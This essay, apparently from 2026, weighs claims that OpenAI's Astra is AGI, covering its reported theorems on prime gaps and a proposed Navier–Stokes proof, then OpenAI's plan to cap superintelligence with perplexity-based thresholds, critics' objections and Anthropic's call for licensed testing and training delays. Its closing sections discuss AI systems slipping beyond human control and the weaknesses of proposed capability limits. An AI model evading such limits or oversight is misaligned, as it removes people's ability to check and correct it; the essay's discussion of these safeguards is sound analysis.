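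Some revisions to tests of intelligence are justified. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. Once people knew this, it was reasonable to stop counting his answers as mathematics. Many people also assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well, and it was reasonable to drop chess as a test when Deep Blue proved them wrong. A revision is suspicious when the only reason for it is that a machine has passed the test.

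ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI wasn't a revision of this kind, because it had announced its position in 2024.

Brockman and Huang did the opposite and made the standard easier to meet. Researchers can test a system against the definition in OpenAI's charter by comparing its work with people's, but they can't test it against a "spiritual concept". Huang started with a fairly demanding condition, running a billion-dollar company, and made it easier by dropping the assumption that the company would last. Chen and colleagues lowered the standard less than their critics claim. They rejected perfection as a requirement, but most definitions of AGI never included it. Their mistake was to treat evidence of general intelligence as evidence of AGI.

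### The mathematical results

The strongest evidence that AI has reached human level in at least one demanding field comes from mathematics. Proving a new theorem is better evidence than a benchmark score because the model can't have memorised the answer. OpenAI published two new results about the gaps between prime numbers when it launched Astra.

The first concerns small gaps between primes. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart, like 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Its proof uses a fixed pattern of 50 numbers that spans a distance of 246. As the pattern slides along the number line, at least two of its numbers are prime infinitely often, and those primes can be at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the bound to 240.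 OpenAI says Astra then helped reduce it to 186.

In the other result, Astra improved one term in a bound on the size of unusually large gaps. That term had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, along with supporting material and an abridged record of the model's reasoning, so specialists can check them. OpenAI's statement that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186 does not make clear how much people contributed.

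Days later OpenAI announced a much larger result, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, with quantities such as speed growing without limit. If the proof holds, AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem 14 years before the date in the experts' 60% forecast.

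The AGI Society reported on 10 September that the proof was still under independent scrutiny. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra had produced it, and OpenAI had used Astra to formalise and verify it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Such a check is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion of its own work, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

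In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the unreleased model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many included formal proofs, and that OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The manuscripts therefore can't all be counted as confirmed theorems.

As the AGI Society points out, an achievement by one model doesn't show what another can do. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it is evidence about OpenAI's unreleased model and supports Brockman's claim about Astra only indirectly.

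These results make it hard to maintain that language models only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence of AGI, because mathematics has exact problems and checkable answers, which suit these systems unusually well. A system could prove important theorems and still be unable to tell which of a client's requests matters most. Chen and colleagues could fairly answer that many excellent mathematicians have the same weakness, but those mathematicians can do many ordinary things that nobody thinks to test.

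### From AGI to limits on superintelligence

By 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's leaders had turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

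Altman gave the reason in a post on X: "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He admitted this was "not a natural position" for him.

To measure progress, the company proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and it comes directly from the loss that developers reduce in training:

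perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model assigns a 10% probability to each word that actually comes next, its average loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. At 50%, the perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Such reasoning produced much of the recent progress on ARC, so a model could become far more capable without its perplexity changing. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they depend on the company's internal code. Unlike a human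 IQ score, which compares a person with other people, perplexity compares models with one another, so it can't show how far a model is above or below human level, which is what the proposed limits concern.

As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

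Critics who count warnings as promotion could read the post as advertising, and shared limits would also restrain OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI has promised to publish its commercially sensitive perplexity figures, and it says its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". If it is describing that cost accurately, the promise and the pause are both evidence that the post is more than advertising.

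A few hours before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed going further through legislation. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, with the power to block their training or release. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic itself delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Given the company's spending commitments, that is a more expensive signal than an essay, though the delay is short.
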